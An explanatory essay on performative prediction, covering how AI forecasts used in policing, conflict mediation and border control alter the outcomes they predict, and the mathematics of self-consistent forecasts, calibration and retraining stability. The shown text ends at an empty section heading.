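# Forecasts that change what they forecast: AI prediction in policing, conflict and migration

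## What does it mean for a forecast to change what it forecasts?

A forecast changes what it forecasts when people act on it and their action alters the outcome. Forecasts about people can have this effect. Police forces use AI forecasts to choose which streets to patrol, foreign ministries use them to decide where to send mediators, and border agencies and aid bodies use them to allocate guards, tents and money. Any of these decisions can change the crime, fighting or migration that was forecast. By contrast, as the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

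Researchers call this influence *performativity*. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) defines it as the causal influence that predictions have on their target. The word comes from the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that a performative utterance is a sentence that does something instead of describing something. Saying "I apologize", for example, is itself an apology. Forecasts mostly work less directly, because someone has to read them and act. An action that an institution takes because of a forecast, such as a patrol, a border operation, mediation or an aid shipment, is an *intervention*.

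### The loop

An imaginary police force has five years of burglary reports and arrest records, sorted by neighbourhood. Analysts fit a model to these records, which means finding a rule that turns what the force knows about a place today into a probability of burglary there next week. Commanders read the model's forecast and intervene by sending two extra patrol cars to the neighbourhood with the highest probability. The outcome is the number of burglaries that week. Officers add what they saw and what residents told them to the force's records. After a few months, the analysts retrain the model by fitting it again with the new records included, and the loop repeats.

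The new records cover weeks when the patrol cars were there. A model cannot allow for that unless somebody adds the patrols to the data, and often nobody does. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the more common practice as training on all the earlier data without explicitly accounting for earlier decisions and interventions.

The loop also occurs well outside policing. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) draw on fifteen years of building such systems for governments. One of their examples is a prosecutor's office that uses a score to decide which cases come first. The score affects which witnesses investigators interview and which evidence they analyse. A case with a low score could end up weak partly because nobody worked on it, and its failure would then go into the data for the next model.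 De Unánue and Sobrino conclude that observing a system can't be cleanly separated from intervening in it. That seems right as a warning, though some data depend less on the intervention than others. For example, a resident who phones about a broken window would probably have phoned wherever the patrol cars were.

### Three channels

Most obviously, a forecast can change an event by prompting someone to intervene. Suppose a ministry sees a high forecast of fighting in a district, and mediators go there and broker a truce, so the fighting never starts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which brought the problem into machine learning, gives a policing example in which forecasts of where crime will happen change where officers are sent, and their presence may deter it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely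 to graduate and then spend extra resources on them.

An intervention can also change what officials record without changing the event itself. Suppose police send a patrol car to a street because of a forecast, and the officers see a drug deal that no one would have reported. The amount of dealing on the street is unchanged, but police records show one more offence. It therefore helps to distinguish *discovered incidents*, which officials record because they were present, from *reported incidents*, which members of the public bring to them. How much this difference distorts police forecasts has to be judged from the evidence on police records.

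The people a forecast describes may also react to it themselves. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the example of a crowd leaving a concert. A navigation app shows a small country road as the fastest way home, enough drivers take it, and the road jams without any official having acted. Migrants who learn that an agency expects crowds at one crossing, and choose another, would be reacting in the same way.

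One forecast can work through all of these channels at once, in opposite directions. Extra patrols might deter some burglars (fewer burglaries), catch more drug deals (more recorded offences) and send the dealers one street over. The agency's data show only the net result. The field's mathematics doesn't separate the channels either. Perdomo and colleagues use a *distribution map*, a rule that gives the data that result from using a particular model, but in its general form the rule doesn't specify why the data changed. That generality is convenient for proving theorems but not much help to a police chief who wants to know whether crime has risen or police are just recording more of it.

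### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if issuing it makes the forecasted event more likely, and *self-defeating* if it makes the event less likely. The same forecast can be either, depending on who reads it. A published forecast of war might prompt mediators to step in. It might also start the process Merton described, in which two governments convinced that war is coming answer each other's "defensive" moves with more of their own, until their stockpiles help to cause the war.

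The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, raised this worry before Merton did. In 1928 he argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome. He illustrated the circularity with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. Holmes should get off early if Moriarty expects him at the terminus, but Moriarty can anticipate that, Holmes can anticipate Moriarty's response, and so on without end. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true under certain conditions.

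Merton named the idea the "self-fulfilling prophecy". His best-known example is an invented bank that is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, but his main subject was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and of many ordinary jobs after the First World War, thousands of Black workers took work from employers facing strikes, which seemed to confirm the unionists' claim. Merton argued that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, because it virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had let Black workers in. He mentioned the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that prevents itself from coming true, only in a footnote.

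Merton required the belief to be false at the outset. The sociologist Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, found this hard to apply. If police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand. Biggs instead asks what would have happened if the police had believed something else and held back. This test suits AI forecasts because a probability of 30% is rarely simply false. Biggs also requires that the people involved misunderstand what they have caused. That is too strict here, because a ministry may fully understand the effects of its warnings.

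Two of Biggs's other points also apply to forecasts. First, the world has to change, not only somebody's perception of it. A patrol that finds more offences has therefore not fulfilled a forecast of more crime, though it may have fulfilled a forecast of more *recorded* crime. Second, the belief has to drive the behaviour. Biggs suspects that white Americans who denied Black children a decent education were acting on hatred and fear, and that the belief in Black inferiority was a rationalization. Similarly, if a commander would have sent the patrol anyway, the forecast had no influence, even if it appears in the paperwork.

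Economists kept working on the problem after the 1950s, but machine-learning researchers worked as if models had no effect on their data until the first version of Perdomo and colleagues' paper appeared in 2020. Its simplest example is a bank that judges a borrower risky and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the older economics dealt with a central forecast about the whole economy. A machine-learning model instead makes a separate prediction for every borrower (or every street), and the effects of these predictions accumulate.

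### Ordinary change and Goodhart's law

Models become less accurate over time for many reasons besides performativity. If a drought raises food prices and more people leave home, a migration model fitted to wetter years becomes less accurate, even if nobody reads its forecasts. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) calls this intrinsic drift, and uses "performative drift" for change that the model's own predictions cause. Both can happen at once, and an ordinary drift detector responds to either without distinguishing them.

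They separate them by experiment. For a while, they replace the model's predictions with arbitrary labels, arranged in a checkerboard pattern across the range of cases, and swap the labels at intervals. If the number of cases in each region rises or falls with these meaningless labels, the predictions are causing the change. The method worked well in tests, with a false alarm rate between 0% and 20%, but the tests used artificial data and datasets into which the researchers had built the feedback themselves. To copy it, a police force would have to issue meaningless forecasts and act on them long enough for an effect to show, which few chiefs seem likely to accept.

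Performativity also differs from Goodhart's law, though people tend to treat it as an example of that law. Goodhart's law, as popularly stated, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, because people game it. Officers under orders to cut burglary might log break-ins as criminal damage, so that the figure improves while the burglaries continue. Performativity doesn't require gaming, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out. The drivers leaving the concert were not trying to fool the app. The measure can also stay accurate when a forecast changes the outcome. If a forecast prompts mediators to prevent a battle, the count of battle deaths is low because few people died.

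Goodhart's law and performativity overlap. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms, and only the "adversarial" one involves other people with aims of their own. The "causal" one, in which the regulator's own action breaks the relationship it relied on, is very close to performativity. The paper's example is a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds so many that the wind changes. Perdomo and colleagues, in turn, count strategic responses to a model as a special case of performativity. It is still useful to distinguish gaming from other reactions to a forecast, because most of the examples above involve no gaming.

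### Three numbers

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives each of 100 districts a 30% chance of fighting and it breaks out in about 30 of them, the forecasts are calibrated. When forecasts are performative, calibration also depends on which frequencies are used. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, the bank's estimate may fit past borrowers on ordinary interest rates very well and still be wrong for a borrower charged the higher rate.

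A forecaster can be calibrated just by giving every district the national average. The *Brier score* rewards both calibration and telling districts apart. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, so lower is better. An 80% forecast of fighting in a district that stays quiet scores 0.8 squared, or 0.64, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster gets by always answering 50%.

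*Risk without intervention* is the probability of the event if nobody acts on the forecast. Suppose this risk was 80% in that quiet district, which stayed quiet because of the mediators. Then the forecast that scored 0.64 was correct about the risk it described. Nobody can check the 80% afterwards, because we can't observe what would have happened without the mediators.

Medicine has the same problem. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) defines a patient's "untreated risk" as the chance of illness if nobody received the treatment, and argues that a doctor needs this figure to decide whether to start treatment. Other kinds of prediction can lead to a "prediction paradox", in which the prediction changes the treatment and the treatment makes the prediction wrong. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) makes a similar distinction in child welfare between the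 risk of harm under officials' past decisions and the risk under a baseline treatment.

Confusing the two can be dangerous. A district might stay calm because mediators go there every spring. A model trained on the district's record without accounting for the mediators would predict a low risk, and a ministry that read this as the risk without mediators might withdraw them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites Koepke and Robinson's phrase "zombie predictions" for the opposite error, risk estimates that stay too high because they ignore recent reforms.

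### Why an institution wants its warnings to fail

A warning can succeed by preventing the event it forecasts. Lenel, Köster and Fritsche (2020) describe a recession forecast that leads a government to take countermeasures, so that the recession comes later or never arrives. Morgenstern's claim that "every forecast must become true, otherwise it is entirely worthless", which they quote in their introduction to *Futures Past*, a history of economic forecasting, is therefore close to backwards for warnings. *Event Prediction in the Big Data Era* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, says that the ultimate purpose of predicting events is usually to change the future. But some forecasts are used to prepare for an event rather than prevent it. An agency that orders beds for 10,000 arrivals, for example, would like the forecast to be right.

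Wanting warnings to prove wrong is still very different from wanting a bad forecaster. Suppose mediation would cut the district's risk of fighting from 80% to 20%. A good forecaster gives 80%, the mediators go, and fighting breaks out one time in five. The average Brier score is 0.52, about twice as bad as the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A bad forecaster gives 20%, the ministry does nothing, and fighting breaks out four times in five. The average score is again 0.52, but the district's risk of fighting is 20% with the good forecaster and 80% with the bad one.

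De Unánue and Sobrino want institutions to judge a model by comparing its effects with those of their previous practice. In this example, institutions using that standard would choose the right forecaster. The standard is harder to apply to a forecaster who exaggerates risk. Suppose the real risk was only 5%, but the forecaster gave 80%, and the mediators went there instead of to another district that needed them. Nothing happened. The district's file would show a high forecast, a mission and then quiet, just as it would if the mediators had averted a war. Merton complained that self-fulfilling prophets can cite the course of events as proof that they were right from the start. An alarmist whose warnings trigger action can likewise cite the absence of war as proof that the warnings were justified.

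## Can a forecast that changes the outcome still come true?

Morgenstern thought a forecast could not come true, at least if people believed it. Friedman (2014), in *Fortune Tellers*, a history of the first American economic forecasters, quotes his view that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". The navigation app that jams a country road seems to support this, but a forecaster who understood the drivers could allow for their reaction. Suppose 600 cars come when the app forecasts 400, and only 400 come when it forecasts 600. Some forecast in between might match the number that come.

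Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper that year, found a condition under which there must be a forecast that changes the outcome and still comes true. Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices, while Simon studied election polls, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

### The 1954 theorem

Let p be the forecast probability of an event, and let the *response function* R(p) be the probability that the event happens after the forecaster issues p. A forecast is *self-consistent* if R(p) = p, meaning that it equals the probability that results from issuing it. The theorem is that if R is continuous (has no jumps) between 0 and 1, at least one self-consistent forecast exists.

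The proof uses the gap R(p) − p. The gap is at least zero when the forecast p is 0, because no probability is below 0, and at most zero when p is 1, because no probability is above 1. If R is continuous, the intermediate value theorem guarantees that the gap is zero for some p from 0 to 1, and at that point R(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil: a line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal.

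Suppose a ministry sends peacekeepers to a district in proportion to the forecast probability of fighting. The actual probability falls in a straight line from 0.7, when the forecast is 0 and no peacekeepers are sent, to 0.2, when the forecast is 1 and the full force is sent. Then R(p) = 0.7 − 0.5p, where p is the forecast, and the self-consistent forecast, where R(p) = p, is about 0.47. A forecaster who announces 47% will be right, because the ministry will send a little under half its force and fighting will break out 47% of the time.

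Finding that number is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the ministry reacted only half as strongly, the self-consistent forecast would rise from 47% to 56%. The theorem also doesn't cover some markets. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

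There can also be several self-consistent forecasts, some with much worse outcomes than others. In Merton's bank, a forecast of either calm or a run would come true if people believed it, so accuracy is no reason to choose one over the other. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) likewise warns that a correct forecast may not lead to a desirable outcome. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and finds that where nearly everyone is a tracker, a trusted forecaster can issue a correct public forecast even when no correct private one is possible.

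### What a threshold does

Institutions often act all at once or not at all. Suppose the ministry sends peacekeepers only if the forecast exceeds 0.5, and that the probability of fighting is 0.7 without them and 0.2 with them. Any forecast above 0.5 brings in the peacekeepers and makes the true probability 0.2, while any forecast up to 0.5 keeps them at home and makes it 0.7, so no forecast is self-consistent. This can happen because the response function is discontinuous and jumps over the diagonal at 0.5.

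The forecaster can get round this by varying the forecast. Across many similar districts, the forecaster issues 0.50 six times in ten and 0.51 four times in ten, at random:

| Forecast | Share of districts | Peacekeepers | Districts where fighting breaks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60% | No | 70% |
| 0.51 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| Average: 0.504 | 100% | In 40% of districts | 50% |

The average forecast is 50.4%, and fighting breaks out in 50% of districts. An auditor who rounds forecasts to the nearest ten per cent would group the two forecasts together and find nothing wrong. Checking them separately would show that one is 20 points too low and the other 31 points too high.

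This forecaster is in effect assigning peacekeepers at random, with each district having a 40% chance of getting them. The forecaster's record looks good, but fighting breaks out in 50 of every 100 such districts. Always forecasting 70% would send peacekeepers to all 100, and fighting would break out in only 20. That forecast would look badly calibrated, even though 70% is exactly the risk without intervention.

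In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, Foster and Hart (2018) call forecasts "leaky" if whoever controls the event sees them first. An opponent who sees the forecast can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. But if the forecaster alternates between 50.01% and 49.99%, the event happens on half the days, which closely matches the forecasts when nearby ones are grouped together. Foster and Hart call this looser standard *smooth calibration*, and prove that a forecaster can always meet it without randomness, whatever the opponent does.

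They show that if the opponent's response is fixed and continuous, most of a smoothly calibrated forecaster's forecasts will eventually be close to self-consistent. This partly answers Palacio-Vera's objection, because the forecaster can find the 1954 solution by trial and error, without knowing the response function in advance.

### Calibration without foresight

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains a family of algorithms, first proposed by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer in 2005, that choose each forecast to offset past errors. In the simplest case, the only aim is for the average forecast to match the average outcome, and the algorithm forecasts 100% if the event happened last time and 0% if it didn't. Over 100 weekly forecasts, the two averages can't differ by more than one percentage point, whatever happens.

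The algorithm would do very badly in the peacekeeper district. After a week of fighting, it forecasts a 100% chance of more fighting, the peacekeepers go, and fighting follows only 20% of the time. After a quiet week, it forecasts 0%, nobody goes, and fighting follows 70% of the time. In the long run, the average forecast and the share of weeks with fighting are both 47%, yet the forecast is wrong about three weeks in four.

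More refined versions check more than the average. For each forecast it could issue next, the algorithm adds up its past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to cases that resemble the present one and to forecasts close to the one being considered. If the total at 100% is zero or positive, meaning outcomes have matched or exceeded the forecasts overall, it issues 100%. If the total at 0% is zero or negative, it issues 0%. Otherwise the total is positive at 0% and negative at 100%, so it must be zero somewhere in between, and the algorithm issues that forecast. Because the weighted past errors cancel out there, the next outcome can't worsen an existing bias.

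### Perdomo's theorem

Juan Carlos Perdomo used these algorithms to answer the 1954 question in a stronger form. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, replaces the single average with a list of tests. Each test, c, gives every case a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the forecast, p, and on what the forecaster knew about the case, x. Let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster passes if, for every test on the list, the weighted average error is within a small tolerance ε of zero:

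|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

A test that weights all cases equally just compares the average forecast with the average outcome. Another test might count only border districts with forecasts near 30%. A forecaster who passes every test on a list is *multicalibrated* with respect to that list, and *performatively* multicalibrated if the tests use outcomes that the forecasts helped to cause. For yes-or-no events, this is equivalent to saying that someone with only a matching set of tests couldn't distinguish the real outcomes from tosses of coins weighted according to the forecasts.

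Perdomo proves that such forecasters exist, and that analysts can find them efficiently, by first solving a problem that looks harder. In each round of a game, the forecaster commits to a rule for turning facts into forecasts. An opponent who can see the rule then picks the next district and decides whether fighting breaks out there. The error-correcting algorithms keep the average error on every test close to zero over many rounds, whatever the opponent does. A ministry that reads forecasts and reacts to them is one possible opponent, and an easier one to handle because it isn't trying to prove the forecaster wrong.

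The forecaster therefore runs the algorithm on n real cases, with the ministry acting on each forecast, and saves the rule from every round. For each later case, the forecaster picks one of the n saved rules at random and uses it to make the forecast. Perdomo shows that the good record from the game also holds for these new cases, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

The ministry's response does not have to be continuous. The 1954 proof needed a continuous response function so that R(p) − p would reach zero. Perdomo's proof instead needs the algorithm's running total of past errors to be continuous and reach zero, and that continuity depends on the tests, not on the ministry. This matters in practice because responses often jump at a threshold. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed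 cut-off. Earlier work on performative prediction had mostly assumed that such jumps do not occur.

The restriction is now on the tests, which must change gradually as the forecast changes. Perdomo's introduction refers to passing all bounded tests, but the formal results cover only tests that are continuous in the forecast. An auditor could catch the peacekeeper lottery by adding a steep test that weights 0.50 at +1 and 0.51 at −1, but the forecaster could then pass by mixing 0.5000 and 0.5001 instead. Only a test that treats every distinct forecast separately, however close together the forecasts are, would be sure to catch this.

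The theorem also needs a lot of data. With ten tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's bound on the error is about 0.12 after 10,000 forecasts and 0.012 after a million. These are worst-case figures, and the actual error might be much smaller. But a ministry that forecasts for 200 districts every month would take about four years to make 10,000 forecasts, and it would have to act on them all that time.

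Perdomo also assumes that a forecast affects only the outcome it predicts, not the facts used to make forecasts. This fits heart disease well, where a forecast may change a patient's treatment but not how many years the patient has already smoked. It fits policing less well, because this month's patrols add to the records that analysts use next month.

### Perfectly calibrated, with the worst possible error

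Perdomo's other main result is a warning about the first. Suppose events follow the forecast closely. When the forecast is 50% or lower, the event's true probability is one percentage point above it, and when the forecast is higher than 50%, the true probability is one point below it. A forecaster who issues 50% half the time and slightly more than 50% the other half passes any continuous test, provided the two numbers are close enough together. The forecasts are nearly identical, so they explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their Brier score is 0.25, almost the worst any single forecast could get in this setting.

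Always forecasting 0% would score 0.01, because the event would then happen 1% of the time. Perdomo takes this as a reason for forecasters to steer, which means lowering their error by changing the world instead of learning about it. But always forecasting 100% would also score 0.01, because the event would happen 99% of the time. If the event is a war, the Brier score gives forecasters no reason to prefer the forecast that leads to peace. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that Oesterheld and colleagues had already made a very similar point about AI systems that predict the effects of their own answers, and had looked for scoring rules that would favour better fixed points.

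The result shows only what can happen. In the peacekeeper example, the lottery has an error of 0.252, close to the lowest available, while always forecasting 70% has an error of 0.41 but prevents far more fighting. So the calibrated forecaster can have nearly the worst error or nearly the best, depending on how the world responds, and can't tell which from its own data. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who is multicalibrated against a set of rival models is also performatively stable, meaning that none of those rivals would do better on the data its forecasts produced.

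Calibrated probabilities may also be easier to guarantee than other useful kinds of forecast. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) considers forecasts that name a set of possible outcomes, which should include the real one, say, 90% of the time. The set "war or peace" always includes the real outcome but gives no information about which will happen. The paper measures feedback by L, an upper limit on how much the probabilities of outcomes can change per unit of change in the model. It proves that if L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the stated success rate and an informative set in every possible environment once the model has become stable. If L is below 1, a method can guarantee both, but the amount of data needed grows by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 when L is 0.5 and 100 when L is 0.9. At the peacekeeper threshold, moving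 the forecast by 0.01 changes the probability of fighting by 0.5, a ratio of 50, which is far above the limit of 1.

### What an official can conclude

Suppose an official knows only that, over several years, fighting broke out in half the districts with forecasts of about 50%. If the ministry keeps responding to forecasts in the same way, she can reasonably expect the same of the next batch, which is enough to decide how many field hospitals to book. But she can't tell from this calibration record that the risk of fighting in a district left alone is 70%, whether peacekeepers help, or whether the forecaster can tell a dangerous district from a safe one. If a budget cut ended the peacekeeping missions, fighting would rise to 70% of districts, and she couldn't have predicted that from the record.

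Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, defend calibration well for ordinary decisions. If forecasts are calibrated, a traveller in a strange city can decide whether to unpack an umbrella without first learning the local forecasters' habits. They argue that smoother standards of calibration lose little of this value, because near the traveller's cut-off it hardly matters which choice he makes. This holds for umbrellas because they have no effect on rain. But peacekeepers cut the risk of fighting by 50 points, and whether they are sent can depend on the difference between two forecasts that a smooth test treats as the same.

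The official would learn much more by splitting the record by whether peacekeepers went. She would see fighting in 70% of the districts without peacekeepers and 20% of the districts with them. Because a lottery decided which districts got them, she could credit the difference to the peacekeepers, as in a clinical trial. Few ministries would knowingly send peacekeepers by lottery, though. If officials instead choose the districts they think most dangerous, the two groups differ from the start, and the same comparison could make a successful mission look useless.

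## What happens when a model is retrained on a world it has changed?

When a model's forecasts become less accurate, analysts usually retrain it on newer records. If the old model's forecasts helped to shape those records, the new model's forecasts will shape the next ones. Depending on how strongly the world reacts to the forecasts, repeated retraining can settle on one model, alternate between several, or diverge.

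### A border crossing

Suppose a border agency forecasts weekly arrivals at a crossing and posts guards in proportion to the forecast. With no guards, 100 people arrive each week. For each extra person forecast, the added guards deter half a person, so arrivals equal 100 − 0.5 × forecast. The agency's model is a single number, which analysts set to the average of recent arrivals because that minimizes squared error on the latest records.

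The first records date from before the agency posted any guards, so the first forecast is 100 arrivals. The agency posts enough guards to cut arrivals to 50, and the retrained model forecasts 50. The agency then posts fewer guards, 75 people arrive, and the next forecast is 75, followed by 62.5. The forecasts settle at 66.7, which matches the number of arrivals. This is the self-consistent forecast whose existence the 1954 theorem guarantees, and the agency has found it without knowing how people react to guards.

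If people react more strongly, with a factor of 1.2 instead of 0.5, a self-consistent forecast still exists, at 45.5, but retraining moves the forecasts away from it. Starting from 50, they run 40, 52, 37.6, 54.9 and so on, and each swing is 20% larger than the last. Eventually the agency alternates between forecasting 100 arrivals, when nobody comes, and forecasting none, when 100 people reach an unguarded crossing.

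### The retraining theorem

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when retraining settles. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a model (in the border example, just the forecast). The *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the data the world produces when θ is in use. Its *sensitivity*, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes from φ to θ:

distance between D(φ) and D(θ) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

Here ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between the two models. The distance between the two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points in one would have to move to turn it into the other. In the border example, ε is 0.5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

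A model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data that its own use produces. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to that data, so retraining returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of any model. In the border example, a forecast of 66.7 is both stable and optimal because its error is zero.

The theorem also depends on the loss, the formula for scoring errors. The loss is *smooth* if moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β. It is *strongly convex* if the slope rises by at least γ for every unit the model moves, so that the loss curves upwards like a bowl. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε is smaller than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model. For squared error in the border example, β and γ are equal, so the theorem applies when ε is less than 1.

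The proof shows that retraining brings any two models closer together. Let G(θ) be the model that best fits the data θ produces.

1. Replacing φ with θ moves the data by at most ε‖θ − φ‖.
2. Because the loss is smooth, this changes the slope of the average loss at any point by at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
3. On φ's data, G(φ) is at the bottom of the bowl, where the slope is zero. On θ's data, the slope at G(φ) is therefore at most βε‖θ − φ‖.
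4. Because the loss is strongly convex, a slope that small means that G(φ) is close to the bottom of the new bowl, G(θ). The distance between them is at most (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the gap between any two models by at most that factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one fixed point, and retraining converges to it from any starting model. In the border example the factor is 0.5, so the forecast's distance from 66.7 halves each round, from 33.3 to 16.7 to 8.3.

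Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail however weakly the world reacts. In their example, the loss is a straight line, so the best fit is always at one end of the allowed range. Using the model at either end shifts the data slightly, which makes the opposite end the best fit, so the model jumps back and forth forever. A loss that isn't smooth, such as one with a sharp corner, can cause similar jumps. If ε is too large, there may be nothing to converge to. Suppose smugglers treat a high forecast as a sign that a crossing is open, and arrivals equal 100 plus the forecast. Each retraining then raises the forecast by 100, but arrivals rise by 100 too, so the forecast is always 100 too low.

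Retraining can settle even when this condition is not met. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real credit records to simulate loan applicants who adjust their finances to suit a bank's model. A gradual form of retraining, which moves the model only part of the way each time, settled when applicants reacted weakly, although even the weakest reactions simulated were too strong for the method's guarantee to apply.

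Large neural networks don't fit the theorem well because their loss isn't convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring changes in a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is also more realistic, since a migrant or a police commander reacts to a forecast, not to the model's parameters.

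### Thresholds, and keeping the old data

A threshold violates the theorem's main assumption, because a tiny change in the forecast can produce a large change in the data. In the district from the previous section, the ministry sends peacekeepers only if the forecast exceeds 50%, and the risk of fighting is 20% with them and 70% without. Retraining on the latest records would make the forecast alternate between 70% and 20%, so the ministry would send peacekeepers every other time.

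Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found a way to get stability in such cases. They use *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss over many rounds is about as low as that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Picking at random from all the models such an algorithm has used gives a stable mixture, meaning that, on average, no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. This holds for any distribution map, including ones with thresholds. The randomness matters because a single stable model may not exist. Even when the world reacts smoothly, a strong enough reaction makes finding a single stable model a problem for which computer scientists expect no efficient general method.

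Refitting the model to all the data so far, instead of just the latest round, is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. In the border example with a factor of 1.2, retraining on only the latest round made the forecasts swing ever more widely. Retraining on all rounds gives forecasts of 100, 50, 46.7, 46 and 45.8, which quickly approach the self-consistent 45.5. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) also proves that reusing data from earlier rounds can make retraining converge faster and in more cases. Institutions often train on all their earlier records anyway, which may already prevent some swings.

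Refitting to all the data prevents these swings but can still lead to bad decisions. In the peacekeeper district, it would keep the forecast around 50%. This would recreate the lottery from the previous section, which is much worse than always sending peacekeepers.

### Why a stable model can be a poor one

An analyst can check whether a model is stable by fitting a new model to the records she already has from when the first was in use. If the new model is no better on those records, the first is stable. But she can't learn from this whether another model would have done better in the world it would have created. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected under such a model provide no reason to replace it.

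Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe a conflict. Suppose half of a country's districts lie on a contested border and half lie inland, and militias arm when they expect fighting. If the forecast is 50% everywhere, fighting breaks out in 60% of border districts and 40% of inland ones. Raising a district's forecast by ten percentage points raises its risk by three.

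The stable model forecasts a 64% chance of fighting on the border and 36% inland, and fighting breaks out at exactly those rates, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with it. The optimal model, which is optimal only in minimizing the forecaster's error, forecasts 75% and 25%, while the actual rates are 67.5% and 32.5%. It is badly calibrated, but its Brier score is slightly better (0.225 against 0.230) because exaggerating makes the outcomes easier to predict. It also makes the border more violent than it is under the stable model.

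The gap between stable and optimal models can be much larger than this. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of all, even when retraining converges. This can happen when ε is between γ/2β and γ/β. For example, suppose the loss is ½θ² − θz, where the data point z equals 0.8θ. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so θ shrinks towards zero. But the performative risk is −0.3θ², which is highest at zero.

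Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. Retraining therefore ends close to the optimum when L is small, but the two models can still be far apart when L is large. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) concludes that retraining isn't, in general, a reliable way to find optimal models.

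Proving that a model is optimal is much harder than proving that it is stable. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, stability is a property of one model, while optimality is a comparison with all possible models. To prove optimality, the analyst would need to know how every other model would perform on the data it would produce if it were used.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts. Suppose model φ is in use and an institution is considering model θ. Then:

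performative risk of θ = error of θ on φ's data + (error of θ on its own data − error of θ on φ's data)

An institution can lower the first part by *learning*, which means fitting the world as it is, and the second by *steering* the world to where θ's errors are smaller. In the conflict example, with the stable model in use at the start, the split looks like this:

| | Keep the stable model | Switch to the optimal model |
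|---|---|---|
| Error on the current data | 0.230 | 0.241 |
| Change in error from moving the data | 0 | −0.016 |
| Performative risk | 0.230 | 0.225 |

The optimal model fits the current world worse. It wins only by steering.

Ordinary retraining ignores the second part because it always picks the model that best fits the latest data. A police force that retrains its model may still change the city, but it isn't choosing models for that effect. An algorithm that minimises performative risk will steer people whenever that lowers its error, whether or not they would want it to. How much it could lower its error this way depends on how far its forecasts can change what people do, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call performative power.

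### Estimating how the world reacts

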